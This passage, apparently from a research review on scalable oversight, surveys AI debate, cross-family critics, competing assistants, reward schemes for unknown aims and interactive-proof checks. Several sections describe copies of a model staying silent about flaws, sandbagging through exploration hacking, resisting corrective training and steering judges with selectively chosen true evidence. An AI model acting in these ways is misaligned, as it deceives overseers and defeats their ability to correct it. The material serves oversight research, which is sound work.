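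Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, offer some support for using a different model. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. One model proposed answers, and either the same model or a different one accepted or rejected them. They measured the benefit of checking as the share of accepted answers that were right, minus the share of all proposed answers that were right. The benefit was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked answers from another family. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

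Some of that pattern may have other causes. A strong model's partners from other families were often weaker than it was, so their answers left more room for improvement. Lu and colleagues also found that Qwen3 models had already checked their own work, unprompted, in 96% of their answers. A second check by the same model is then mostly left with errors that the first one missed, just as a critic is left with the flaws that its copy failed to catch.

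### What an opposed role can add

A critic that is a copy of the defender may still notice flaws that the defender missed, because it has a different job. A model can miss a flaw because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it, or because it never examined the step. While writing the proof, the defender may have assumed that the group was linear without checking. A copy rewarded for finding flaws has a reason to examine step 112, and it may know enough to see that the group isn't linear.

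Suppose that half of the flaws in a defender's finished proofs come from inattention and half from ignorance. If a copy of the defender acts as critic and finds 80% of the inattention flaws but none of the ignorance flaws, it finds 40% of all flaws, so *f* is 0.4. With the judge from the earlier example, the reward gap is 0.24. A critic with entirely separate knowledge that found 80% of both kinds would double the gap to 0.48.

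Copies of a model can find flaws in each other's work, as the critics did in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues and by Elasky and colleagues. But neither team compared an opposed copy with a neutral copy told to look just as hard for flaws, so the results don't show how much the opposition contributed.

Having a model review its own work in a new session may add little. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, according to the run logs. The same model then reviewed them, either in the original conversation or in a new session that contained only the finished work. Its F1 score was 27.1% in the original conversation and 28.6% in a new session, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model had no opponent and no reward for winning in either condition.

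Assigning an assistant to argue the other side can't give it knowledge it lacks. If the model has wrongly learned that groups built this way are linear, a stronger incentive to object will only make the critic object to some other step.

Self-play might increase the proportion of errors that both copies miss. Suppose that the critic can find the error in 60 of every 100 flawed proofs. Training teaches the defender to stop making the errors the critic can find, which is a real improvement. If it succeeds completely, the critic can find none of the errors that remain, and the reward gap falls to zero. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, accuracy with a critic levelled off below accuracy with the answer key. Shared blind spots or the judge's limitations could explain this.

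### Critics from another family

The direct test would be to replace the critic with an equally capable model from another family, but Elasky and colleagues have not published one. In all five pairings in their paper, the judge came from the same family as the model that played defender and critic. Their post about the same research, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026, rewritten in June), acknowledges that the judge's and critic's failures may be highly correlated as a result. With their larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. The critic tends to be wrong on harder questions, which explains some of the drop, but the judge evidently provided little protection against the critic's mistakes.

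A reader of the post suggested that models from the same family might understand each other's arguments better, which would help the judge, but might also overlook the same errors. The authors replied that they thought shared errors were the more likely effect and that they would test critics from other families within days. Neither the paper nor the post includes those results, and the authors do not appear to have published them elsewhere.

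Song's experiment comes closest, although its reviewers listed errors and did not debate. Two reviews by Claude in new sessions found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by Claude and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. Of the errors that either review found, both found 52% when Claude did both reviews and 41% when the second reviewer was the other model.

The advantage may come from the second model's ability, because the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4. A weaker outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Because the errors were planted, the experiment shows how much two reviewers overlap but not whether a critic overlooks the mistakes it would naturally make itself.

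A better test would use the defenders' own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a paper on medical questions about images, describes a suitable design. Each model checks its own wrong answers and those of every other model, with the source hidden. The analysis then adjusts for how lenient each checker is and how easily each model's errors are accepted. Any remaining tendency for models to accept their own errors is evidence of a shared blind spot. Adding an opposed critic and a neutral one to each pairing would also show whether the incentive to object helps a copy catch errors it would otherwise miss.

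## When the assistants' aims are opposed, merely different, or shared

A critic may find the flaw in step 112 and still leave it out of its critique. Zero-sum rewards give it a reason to report the flaw, but a developer chooses only the reward, not the model's aims, which also depend on earlier training unrelated to debate.

### Rewards and acquired aims

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) treats a model's preferences as unknown to whoever deploys it. Learning to predict text gives a model its first tendencies, and later training modifies them in complicated ways, so the resulting preferences may not match the reward used at any one stage. "Preferences" can be shorthand for a consistent pattern in the model's choices.

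Zero-sum rewards can therefore produce a critic that opposes the defender on most subjects but not all. Suppose a critic reports every flaw it finds except those of one kind, which make up 2% of flaws and which it reports only 10% of the time. If the other numbers match the earlier reward-gap example, the gap for that kind of flaw falls from 0.36 to 0.036. The gap over all flaws is still 0.354, so a developer who measured only the average would hardly notice. Google DeepMind's test with a defender told to give wrong answers provides little evidence about this risk, because the defender's aim came only from a prompt.

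An assigned side can also differ from what the assistant believes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) measured models' beliefs before they debated and found that the models argued more persuasively for the side they already believed. Debate relies on the false side being harder to argue, but an assistant that believes the false side may argue it as well as its opponent argues the true one.

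### Advisers whose biases cancel out

A second adviser can help even if its aims aren't the exact opposite of the first one's, but the direction of its bias matters. *A model of expertise* (2001) studies a decision maker who consults two perfectly informed experts in turn. Consulting both is never better than consulting one if they are biased in the same direction, but always better if they are biased in opposite directions. Even then the experts withhold some information, although allowing a rebuttal can lead them to reveal everything they know.

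*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to a user who consults several AI systems, none of which fully shares the user's aims. In the paper's example, a doctor consults systems that aim for good patient treatment but also favour the drugs of the companies behind them. Each drug has only one maker, so the favouritism cancels out on average if every maker takes part.

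The general condition concerns utilities, which are numbers describing how much someone values each outcome. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's utility from action *a* when the truth is *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be assistant *i*'s. There must be non-negative weights *w*ᵢ that add up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every possible truth

|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε.

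A small ε means that some weighted average of the assistants' utilities is close to the user's, apart from a constant, and nobody needs to know the weights.

The table applies this to two advisers on proof steps. Each values a correct verdict at 1 and its favourite verdict at 2, so each would rather the judge reach its favourite verdict than the correct one.

| Step and verdict | Judge | Adviser favouring acceptance | Adviser favouring rejection | Average of the advisers |
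|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, accepted | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Sound, rejected | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Unsound, accepted | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Unsound, rejected | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The advisers' average utility is always the judge's utility plus 1, so ε is zero. Suppose the judge hears only the results of the weak check from the earlier persuasion example. Out of 100 steps, the check passes all 30 sound ones and 30 of the 70 unsound ones, and the judge gets 70 verdicts right. If either adviser revealed everything, the judge would get all 100 right. Over the 100 steps, the adviser favouring acceptance would lose 30 points and the adviser favouring rejection would gain 90. Their average gain is 30, the same as the judge's.

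Competition works in the model because full disclosure leads to the same verdicts whichever adviser provides it, and anything that helps the judge raises the advisers' average payoff. So whenever the judge could do better, at least one adviser gains by revealing more.

If both advisers favour acceptance, they would each lose 30 points under full disclosure. Neither has a reason to go beyond the weak check, so the judge stays at 70 correct verdicts. Weighting the advisers' utilities differently doesn't help, because the two are identical and any weighted average of them is the same. Full disclosure by both is also an equilibrium, since neither could then hide anything alone, but neither has an incentive to move towards it.

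### What the competition results guarantee

Collina and colleagues prove three results that compare the user's utility at equilibrium with what the user would get from one perfectly aligned assistant. They measure utility on a scale from 0 to 1.

- If an aligned assistant could lead the user to the best action that everyone's combined information supports, the user loses at most 2ε by relying on competing assistants.
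- If an aligned assistant could only give the user good estimates of each action's value, a similar guarantee covers a user who reports beliefs honestly and usually picks the action that looks best. The possible loss grows with the errors in the estimates.
- If the user evaluates all the assistants and then works only with the most useful one, the loss is again at most 2ε, however much or little an aligned assistant could have taught the user.

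The guarantee for honest reporting is hard to use as published. With two possible actions, the formulas require about 600 trillion rounds of conversation to keep the estimates within 0.1 of the truth 99% of the time. The alternative, choosing the most useful assistant, requires the user to know how well each one performs. An overseer who can't judge step 112 can't measure that directly.

The assistants must also take one another into account. In another of the paper's examples, a prosecutor and a defence attorney each plan an investigation as if the judge had no other adviser. The judge then reaches the right verdict two-thirds of the time, the same rate as convicting everyone. The model also gives all the assistants the same evidence, so it avoids the problem of the drug companies that couldn't test each other's products.

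Collina and colleagues suggest that the averaging condition could arise by accident, if many developers aimed at the user's preferences and missed in random directions. For a yes-or-no verdict on a step that is either sound or unsound, their formula requires 254 independently trained assistants for a 95% chance of bringing ε below 0.1. Developers who use similar data and methods may miss in the same direction, and adding more of their models wouldn't remove that shared bias.

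Their experiments give some evidence that useful averages exist. GPT-4.1-mini scored 1,000 ethical scenarios, using one prompt to represent the user and 100 rephrasings to represent imperfect assistants. The best weighted combination of the rephrasings had about 52% less squared error than the best single one. For film ratings, where viewers' real average ratings represented the user, the reduction was about 75%. A simple average did poorly in both cases. In survey data, combinations of nine language models' answers also matched individual people better than any single model did. But the theorems require the error to be small for every action and every possible truth, and these experiments measured only average error.

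The researchers also computed equilibria for small games in which up to six assistants competed for the user to choose them. The user's worst equilibrium never fell below the theoretical limit, and most were above it. Adding a second assistant usually brought a significant gain. The assistants in these games were tables of payoffs, so the simulations check the theory but don't show how language models would behave.

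This analysis assumes throughout that the assistants' aims stay fixed while they compete. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. It reports experiments showing that optimising language models for success with customers, voters or social media audiences can make them misaligned. Competing for a judge's approval might change the assistants' aims in a similar way, and the changes would not necessarily cancel out.

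### When both assistants prefer silence

Assistants that share an aim are a danger when that aim conflicts with the overseer's, but not when it is to find the right answer. When Jiang and colleagues told assistants to settle their disagreement, the assistants cooperated openly, and the judge did better than after a debate.

Suppose the critic and the defender are copies of a model that has come to favour a certain outcome, such as getting one kind of proof accepted. Reporting the flaw in step 112 would earn the critic a reward but prevent that outcome. If the critic cares more about the outcome than the reward, it raises a minor objection instead, and the judge sees what looks like an ordinary debate. The copies wouldn't need to communicate, since each could expect the other to act as it would.

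In self-play, a zero-sum reward gives the model the same total whichever copy wins, so a model that maximized only the total would gain nothing by exposing the other copy's flaws. But training normally adjusts each role based on that role's own reward. If the critic occasionally reports a flaw in the defender's proof and wins, training makes the critic more likely to report flaws and the defender less likely to repeat that one.

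To keep quiet, the critic has to withstand this correction. In 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues set out what has to happen for training to remove an unwanted behaviour:

1. Training includes cases that would bring out the behaviour.
2. The model sometimes departs from it.
3. Departing from it changes the reward.
4. The training algorithm turns that difference into a change in the model.
5. The change carries over to other cases.

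If any of these conditions fails, the behaviour can persist. Ordinary faults in training can cause such a failure, even if the model isn't acting strategically. Opposed rewards help mainly with the third condition, and only if the judge recognises that the critic's objection is right. They don't ensure that training includes the relevant proofs.

### Experiments on holding back

A model can also avoid correction through exploration hacking, which means seldom trying the behaviour that training would reinforce. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, deliberately produced models that underperformed on selected tasks and resisted later training on them, while performing normally on related tasks. Current frontier models sometimes reasoned explicitly about limiting their exploration when they had enough information about their training.

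Brown and colleagues studied the same problem in debate. In one experiment, they gave a critic the habit of accepting false answers to health questions, although it could answer those questions correctly on its own. They then rewarded it for correct verdicts. With a judge that penalised every missed lie, the critic went from catching about 8% of the lies about health to about 74% by the end, and was still improving. A critic without the habit had levelled off near 90% long before. The less reliably the judge penalised missed lies, the further the first critic lagged behind, even though a correct verdict always had the highest expected reward.

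The researchers had trained only the critic in that experiment, so they also trained a model to play both sides of zero-sum debates. The model had previously learned to give wrong answers on every subject. During debate training, its instructions were to keep underperforming on health questions, about 14% of the total, and to answer the rest normally. Its accuracy recovered much more slowly on health than on the other subjects, and longer debates slowed the recovery further.

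This happened because lessons learned on other subjects had stopped carrying over to health, though it looked like successful coordination between the two sides. The debaters agreed with each other less often on health questions than on other subjects. They were also bad at underperforming, and the judges tended to penalise their attempts. Accuracy recovered equally fast on health and other subjects when health questions made up half of the training, but accuracy on health barely rose when training included none. Without the instruction to underperform, learning on other subjects carried over to health almost completely.

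The results come from fairly small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the researchers did not test realistic countermeasures. Still, the results show how a harmful tendency could survive zero-sum training without skilful deception or coordination. If a critic holds back only on proofs about linear groups, and such proofs are rare in training, rewarding it for exposing flaws elsewhere may not correct this. Brown and colleagues could rebalance the training because they knew which subject to add, but a developer facing an unknown aim would not know what to add.

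Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* recommends training debaters and critics intensively on flaws that people have inserted or already know about. It also suggests using diverse models and training all of them on the best performance any of them achieves. If one model reported a flaw, the others would then be trained on its report. Both measures depend on recognising a useful critique, so they offer less protection against flaws that no person knows about.

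### True statements chosen for another purpose

An assistant that wins a debate honestly can still choose which true evidence to present. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes an imagined debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One assistant proves that it is, and chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the right verdict but may also form a belief about the cause, which nobody debated. The opponent has little reason to object if the evidence is accurate and the reward depends only on the verdict.

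Holland and colleagues analyse this freedom mathematically in doubly-efficient debate, where the defender reports a probability at each step and the critic can challenge inaccurate reports. The protocol has to tolerate small errors, because even an honest defender estimates the probabilities from samples. If the defender shifts every report up or down by a small enough amount Δ, depending on a hidden yes-or-no fact, its chance of winning therefore barely changes.

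Over a debate of *T* steps, the information revealed about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, where Δ is the size of the shift, until there is little left to reveal. A larger shift raises this minimum but makes the defender more likely to lose. In the most favourable case for the defender, the theorem's safe range ends at a shift of 1/2,400, and at that size Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. Arguments in ordinary language may leave much more room for selective emphasis, but the paper doesn't measure them.

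As a partial remedy, the critic may also challenge the average error over the last *W* steps. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, but a persistent shift in one direction remains. Averaging over 100 steps can reveal a shift one-tenth the size of the smallest shift detectable from a single step. An honest defender who is right still wins with a probability of at least 3/5, and a defender whose shift is large enough for the window to detect wins with a probability of at most 1/150.

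The assistants do the same amount of sampling at each step, but the judge has more to check. A window covering the whole debate would remove much of the saving that makes the protocol attractive. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the strategy they studied, and do not guarantee that a transcript reveals nothing else.

How much this matters depends on how the transcript is used. A developer who uses only the verdict as a training reward can discard the arguments. An overseer who reads them may correctly conclude that the bridge is unsafe but be wrong about how it became unsafe.

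### Rewards designed for unknown aims

Bergemann and colleagues ask whether better rewards could discipline assistants whose aims the developer doesn't know. They add a reward to whatever the assistant already values and assume that the assistant acts to maximize the total. The theory doesn't cover a trained model that doesn't respond to rewards this way. They use deliberately simple examples and haven't tested them on language models.

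| Scheme | What the developer must know | Does it work if both AIs lean the same way? |
|---|---|---|
| Score each assistant's report against the other's | What each possible kind of assistant expects the other to report, and what it prefers | Yes |
| Make each assistant's reward depend on the difference between their answers | The exact relation between their biases | No, the biases must be opposed |
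| Let a biased monitor choose the stronger assistant's reward from a menu | An upper limit on the monitor's bias, and the form of both AIs' preferences | Yes |

Peer scoring uses the fact that what an assistant has found affects what it should expect the other to have found. One of the paper's examples can be recast in terms of step 112, which is equally likely to be valid or invalid. If it is valid, neither assistant finds a flaw. If it is invalid, exactly one of them does. Both would prefer the judge to approve it. The reward cancels out that preference and adds a multiple of the following score:

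| An assistant's own report | The other reports no flaw | The other reports a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Flaw | 1 | −1 |

An assistant that found the flaw knows that the other found nothing. If the other reports honestly, reporting the flaw scores 1 and hiding it scores 7/9. An assistant that found nothing believes there is a two-thirds chance that the other also found nothing, so an honest report scores 5/9 on average and inventing a flaw scores 1/3. Both assistants therefore score higher by reporting honestly, even though they share a bias and the developer has no answer key.

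This example has another equilibrium besides honesty. If one assistant always reports a flaw and the other never does, the judge rejects every step and neither assistant can gain by changing, so training could settle there. The scores also depend on exactly one assistant finding each flaw, which wouldn't happen if both missed the same flaws.

Coupled rewards apply when two assistants know the right answer but have opposite biases. Suppose the answer is a number, and one assistant wants the reported figure to be 3 too high while the other wants it 3 too low. Penalising disagreement alone could lead them to agree on a wrong number. In the scheme of Bergemann and colleagues, the developer can infer how biased each assistant is from the difference between their answers, and the reward then cancels those biases. At one setting, each answer is off by 0.3, and other settings bring the error as close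 to zero as the developer likes. This works only because the developer knows how one bias depends on the other. If the biases could vary independently, the developer could no longer infer them from the difference.

In the monitor scheme, a strong assistant knows the right answer, which is a number between 0 and 1, and a weaker monitor doesn't. The monitor can measure the assistant's bias, perhaps by reading its reasoning, but has a bias of its own. More control lets the monitor correct the assistant more precisely, but towards the answer the monitor prefers.

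For example, suppose the monitor wants answers to be 0.1 too high, and the assistant either has no bias or wants them 0.3 too high. By the paper's formulas, if the chance of a biased assistant is below about 9%, the developer should let the monitor choose only between the assistant's answer and a fixed default. Between about 9% and 12%, the developer should let the monitor limit the range of permitted answers. Above about 12%, the developer should let the monitor set the assistant's rewards freely, which always leaves an error of 0.1.

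A carefully designed menu of rewards can remove even that error. The monitor reports the assistant's bias, and the report determines a reward that cancels it. The menu also includes rewards for extreme answers, such as 1.6, which the assistant prefers only if the monitor has misreported the bias. Those answers would harm the monitor more than misreporting could benefit it, so it reports truthfully. However, the monitor must measure the bias very accurately, because honestly misjudging it by 0.05 would trigger an extreme answer 5% of the time.

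## Checking a single untrusted assistant without an opponent

The reward schemes of Bergemann and colleagues still depend on how the assistants respond to rewards. If a false claim is likely to fail a test whatever the assistant says, the overseer needs no assumption about the assistant's aims, and one assistant is enough.

For example, suppose an assistant claims that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices (tables of numbers), *A* and *B*, gives a third matrix *C*. Redoing the calculation by the usual method takes a billion multiplications. In Freivalds' check, the overseer instead picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes about three million multiplications. If *C* is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so twenty checks with fresh random columns miss the error less than once in a million times.

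Computer scientists call a procedure of this kind an interactive proof. A prover makes a claim and answers questions about it, and a verifier with much less time or computing power accepts or rejects the claim. Here the assistant is the prover and the overseer is the verifier. The procedure needs two properties:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest prover can get it accepted with high probability.
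- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, no prover can get it accepted with more than a small probability, whatever it says.

The overseer doesn't need to trust the assistant, because soundness holds whatever the assistant's aim. Completeness still requires an assistant that is able and willing to answer. If it isn't, the overseer will reject true claims, which wastes work but doesn't lead the overseer to accept false ones. If the verdicts are used as a training reward, the reward gap for honest provers is at least the chance of accepting a true claim minus the largest chance of accepting a false one.

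The adviser in the courtroom example was able to mislead the judge with truthful reports because it chose which test to run. In an interactive proof, the verifier chooses the test, usually at random and after the prover has made its claim.

### Why human judgment gets in the way

In the classical theory, one prover can convince a fast verifier of any true claim in PSPACE, the same class that debate reaches. The method rewrites a calculation as polynomials, so that "x and y" becomes *x* × *y*. The verifier can then ask what the result would be if *x* were 17 instead of 0 (false) or 1 (true). A false claim that looks right for zeros and ones can be detected at most other values. The method doesn't extend to steps that need human judgment, because a mathematician can say whether step 112 is valid but not what would follow if its validity were 17.

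Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) argue in *How to Avoid Debate* that classical results don't carry over to AI safety mainly because they assume that the calculation has a complete mathematical description. Human judgment and outside databases such as the web are instead oracles, which the verifier can query but not inspect.

Other one-prover methods can't solve the problem in general. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that for some calculations of *t* steps, no verifier can check the result with substantially fewer than *t* queries to the oracle. This holds even if the verifier can question the prover over many rounds and only has to withstand provers with limited computing power, because the result may depend on one oracle answer in an unpredictable place. A verifier that makes few queries will probably miss it, and then can't tell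 a true claim from a false one.

The theorem concerns an oracle whose answers are completely random. Human judgments follow patterns, so a method that exploited those patterns might do better, but nobody has found one yet.

Debate avoids the problem because an honest opponent can point to the wrong answer, which leaves the judge very little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a circuit of *s* simple logical operations can answer a question, the judge has to inspect at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits of the debate, or about 23 bits for a million operations.

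### Conclusions that survive a few wrong answers

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two models with the right incentives and equal abilities. They worry most that it also needs one of the models to be truthful. They ask when a single model could convince an overseer instead. Their main answer is that it could when the calculation is ε-robust, meaning that its result stays the same when up to a share ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.

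Suppose an assistant reaches a conclusion from 10,000 judgments that a person could make, and the calculation still gives the right conclusion if up to 5% of them are wrong. If the conclusion is false, more than 5% of the assistant's judgments must be wrong. A check of one randomly chosen judgment therefore fails to find an error at most 95% of the time, and *n* such checks all fail with probability at most 0.95ⁿ, which is 4.8% for 59 checks. The same 59 checks would be enough for a million judgments, because the number depends only on the share of errors the calculation tolerates and the risk the overseer accepts.

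Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement because people make mistakes, and a conclusion that a few mistaken judgments could overturn doesn't mean much. But the requirement is demanding. In their example of training a model to write long legal contracts, a person would have to confirm that every passage is correct. Sampling can rule out a contract with many bad passages, but if just one of 1,000 passages is wrong, the contract still fails, and 59 random checks would miss that passage about 94% of the time.

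The calculation also assumes that an honest assistant gives exactly the answers a person would give. In practice, a model would have to predict those answers. If it gets 1% wrong, the overseer will reject a true conclusion about 45% of the time, because at least one of the 59 checks will fail. Tolerating such errors requires more checks. With 200 checks and up to four failures allowed, this assistant would pass about 95% of the time, and a false conclusion would pass less than 3% of the time.

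### Tying the assistant to its answers

Sampling works only if the answers the overseer checks are the ones the assistant used. Suppose the assistant reached its conclusion by wrongly answering "yes" to question 37. If the overseer asks about question 37, the assistant can say "no", pass the check and keep its conclusion. The overseer therefore needs to know that the assistant committed to its answers before learning which ones would be checked, and that the conclusion follows from those answers.

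Chen and colleagues use a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. The procedure has four steps:

1. The assistant computes a fingerprint of each question and answer, then of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until one fingerprint remains. It sends this one to the overseer.
2. Using an established cryptographic protocol, it proves that it knows a list with this fingerprint and that the claimed conclusion follows from the list.
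3. The overseer picks entries at random. For each one, the assistant reveals the question, the answer and the fingerprints that connect them to the final one.
4. The overseer puts the same questions to a person and compares the answers.

For a list of a million entries, each check involves about 20 connecting fingerprints. To change an entry later, the assistant would have to find different data with the same fingerprint, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The guarantee therefore covers only assistants with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give a version that holds against assistants with unlimited computing power, but it requires more work from the verifier, especially when later questions depend on earlier answers.

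A second method doesn't need robustness but requires the oracle's answers to follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so a single query at a random point almost certainly exposes a false list. A developer can put a database into this form, but nobody knows how to do the same for human judgment.

### Restoring the assistant to a saved state

An overseer who controls the computer that runs a model can save the model's state and restore it later. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this in place of fingerprints. The overseer saves the state after the model has worked out its answers, asks one question, restores the state and asks the next. Because the model has no record of the earlier questions, its reply to each question doesn't depend on the others. Its replies therefore amount to a fixed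 list, even though the model never sends the whole list.

The overseer must also check that the conclusion follows from the list. A single wrong step in that calculation could change the conclusion, and random sampling would probably miss it. The model therefore has to encode its record of the calculation with an error-correcting code, which makes any two different records differ in many places. The overseer can then detect a false record by reading a small part of it.

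This method works against a model with unlimited computing power and needs no cryptography. Guan and colleagues see avoiding cryptography as an advantage because AI is casting doubt on cryptographic assumptions. They cite AI-discovered results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis (the assumption that a certain logic problem takes exponential time to solve) and an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that works only if those results hold. They describe the results against the hypothesis as still under review. On an ordinary calculation that consults no oracle, their prover also took about half as long as that of a leading cryptographic system.

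The guarantee fails if the model can use storage that the overseer doesn't restore, such as a file, a tool's log or another model. An agent with access to any of these could use it to keep track of earlier questions. The overseer also needs control of the machine, which a customer using another company's model over the internet doesn't have.

Guan and colleagues tested how much computation the method needs, using the handwritten digits and the type of classifier that Irving and colleagues had used for their debate experiment. The oracle was a classifier that took six random pixels of an image and output whether they looked like a particular digit. The calculation ran the oracle on many such sets of pixels and took a majority vote. The largest vote used 2²⁶ sets, or about 67 million.

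The verifier needed a median of about 76 oracle queries, whether the vote used 256 sets or 67 million. At most one false result in a trillion would pass. For the largest votes, the verifier took about an eighth as long as running the calculation directly, while the prover took about 60 times as long.

The number of queries was low partly because the votes were lopsided. The researchers chose images for which at least an eighth of the answers could be wrong without changing the result, and the median fraction was about 31%. If that fraction were 5%, the same certainty would take about 550 queries. The researchers acknowledge that the verifier didn't need a prover for this task, since it could have estimated the majority from about as many random sets of pixels. The experiment therefore shows how many queries the method needs, but not that it can oversee work the verifier couldn't otherwise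 judge.

### When the person checking also makes mistakes

In these methods, a program acts as the verifier and people's judgments count as correct by definition. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, from September 2026, instead treats the person as a verifier who may carry out a check incorrectly.

Its main example is a conference organiser who asks a model for a schedule without conflicts. Before questioning the model, the organiser lists every requirement, such as a speaker's two sessions not overlapping. The organiser then picks requirements at random, asks the model to point to the relevant entries, and compares those entries with the original records. If the schedule breaks any of the *J* requirements, each check has at least a 1/*J* chance of picking a broken one.

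Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly executed check, here 1 − 1/*J*, and let *c* be the lowest chance that the person executes a check correctly. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The organiser rejects the schedule at the first failed check, and accepts it once the product of these probabilities falls to the risk they are willing to take. The chance of accepting a false claim is at most that risk, however the model adapts its answers. The organiser may also check suspicious entries, but only the random checks are certain to count as evidence.

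For a schedule with 100 requirements, a 90% chance of executing each check correctly and a 5% limit on false acceptance, the organiser needs 332 passed random checks. Checking every requirement twice would be easier, since it takes 200 checks and misses a conflict at most 1% of the time.

Longer reviews also reject more true claims, because every check is another chance for the person or the model to make a mistake. Even if the person carried out 99.9% of checks correctly and the model never made a mistake, the organiser would need 299 passed checks and could guarantee only about a 74% chance of accepting a sound schedule.

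Small checks can still be better than one large check. Suppose a person has a fixed amount of effort to spend checking a matrix product, and should accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and a right one at least 90% of the time. In a worked example with assumed error rates, five of Freivalds' checks meet both targets, with rates of at most 3.3% and at least 91%. Redoing the whole multiplication gives 6.2% and 94%, missing the first target because the person may make a mistake. It would meet both targets if it were half as demanding as assumed.

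No experiment has measured these error rates in people. The guarantee must hold even when the model presents accurate evidence in a confusing way, so an average success rate wouldn't be enough.

The researchers did run simulations in which a second model questioned the first and decided whether to accept its answer. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test. The table shows the shares of initially right and initially wrong answers that the second model accepted unchanged.

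| Assistant and questioner | Test | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 67% | 15% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 54% | 4% | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 25% | 32% | −0.07 |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 73% | 37% | 0.37 |

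The negative gap could be chance, but Haiku's approval of an answer to the harder questions clearly didn't indicate that the answer was right. These results don't test the guarantee, because the questioners chose their own questions and didn't follow the formal rules. They suggest that free questioning of one assistant becomes unreliable when the questioner can't check the replies. Critics also failed to help weak judges when the judges couldn't check what they were told.

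### What each approach has to assume

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes another way around the impossibility result. Whoever answers the oracle's questions digitally signs each answer, so the assistant can't invent answers and the overseer doesn't have to repeat the questions. The signer must be trustworthy and must answer every question the calculation requires. This could work when the signer is a laboratory or a database, but it saves no human effort when a person has to make all the judgments.

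| Approach | Assumption about the assistants | Assumption about the task | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | One argues honestly, with unlimited computing power | The debate can reach a point the judge can settle | A judge who rules correctly on that point |
| Li and colleagues' debate | One argues honestly | Small errors in the parts can't easily overturn the conclusion | A judge who rules correctly on the final claim |
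| One assistant with fingerprints | Limited computing power | The conclusion is robust, and the procedure is fixed in advance | A secure hash function |
| One assistant with restored states | No outside memory | The conclusion is robust, and the procedure is fixed in advance | Control of the machine |
| One assistant with signed answers | Limited computing power | The procedure is fixed in advance | A trusted signer who answers every question |
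| A person questioning one assistant | None for soundness | Random checks have a known chance of exposing a false claim | A known limit on the person's errors |

The one-assistant methods don't need opposed aims, equal capability or separate blind spots. If an assistant mistakenly treats a group as linear, that counts as a wrong answer like any other. But every method in the table still depends on someone's judgment being right, so the error will get through if the person who checks step 112 makes the same mistake.

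Like these methods, efficient forms of debate limit how sensitive a conclusion can be. Li and colleagues' debate protocol requires stable breakdowns, and they describe Chen and colleagues' robustness as a special case of these. In the example of 99 papers, an assistant that falsely claims a two-thirds majority must have misdescribed at least 17 of them. Sampling from all 99 papers takes 16 checks to bring the risk of missing every false description below 5%. Sampling only from the 66 that supposedly support the claim takes 11 checks, and Li and colleagues' broader condition allows this targeted sampling.

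Because the critic in their protocol picks papers by a fixed rule, a program could apparently do the same job, as long as someone confirmed that each breakdown of the argument was legitimate. For conclusions of this kind, an opponent may add little to random checks by the overseer. An opponent is more valuable when it can identify which steps to check. If step 112 is the only bad step in the 200-step proof, 59 random checks will miss it about 70% of the time, while a critic that understands linear groups can point to it directly.

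Debate has two other advantages. Chen and colleagues' methods require a complete description of the procedure before the exchange begins, and they leave open how to check tasks that nobody knows how to do. In Li and colleagues' method, the defender can work out how to break down the argument during the debate.

Debate's other advantage appears when the task doesn't meet the condition. In Li and colleagues' debate, the critic then wins, and prover-estimator debate gives no answer, according to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. With one assistant, soundness depends on robustness, so an overseer who wrongly assumes that a conclusion is robust may accept a false one.

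### Which reasoning tasks are robust

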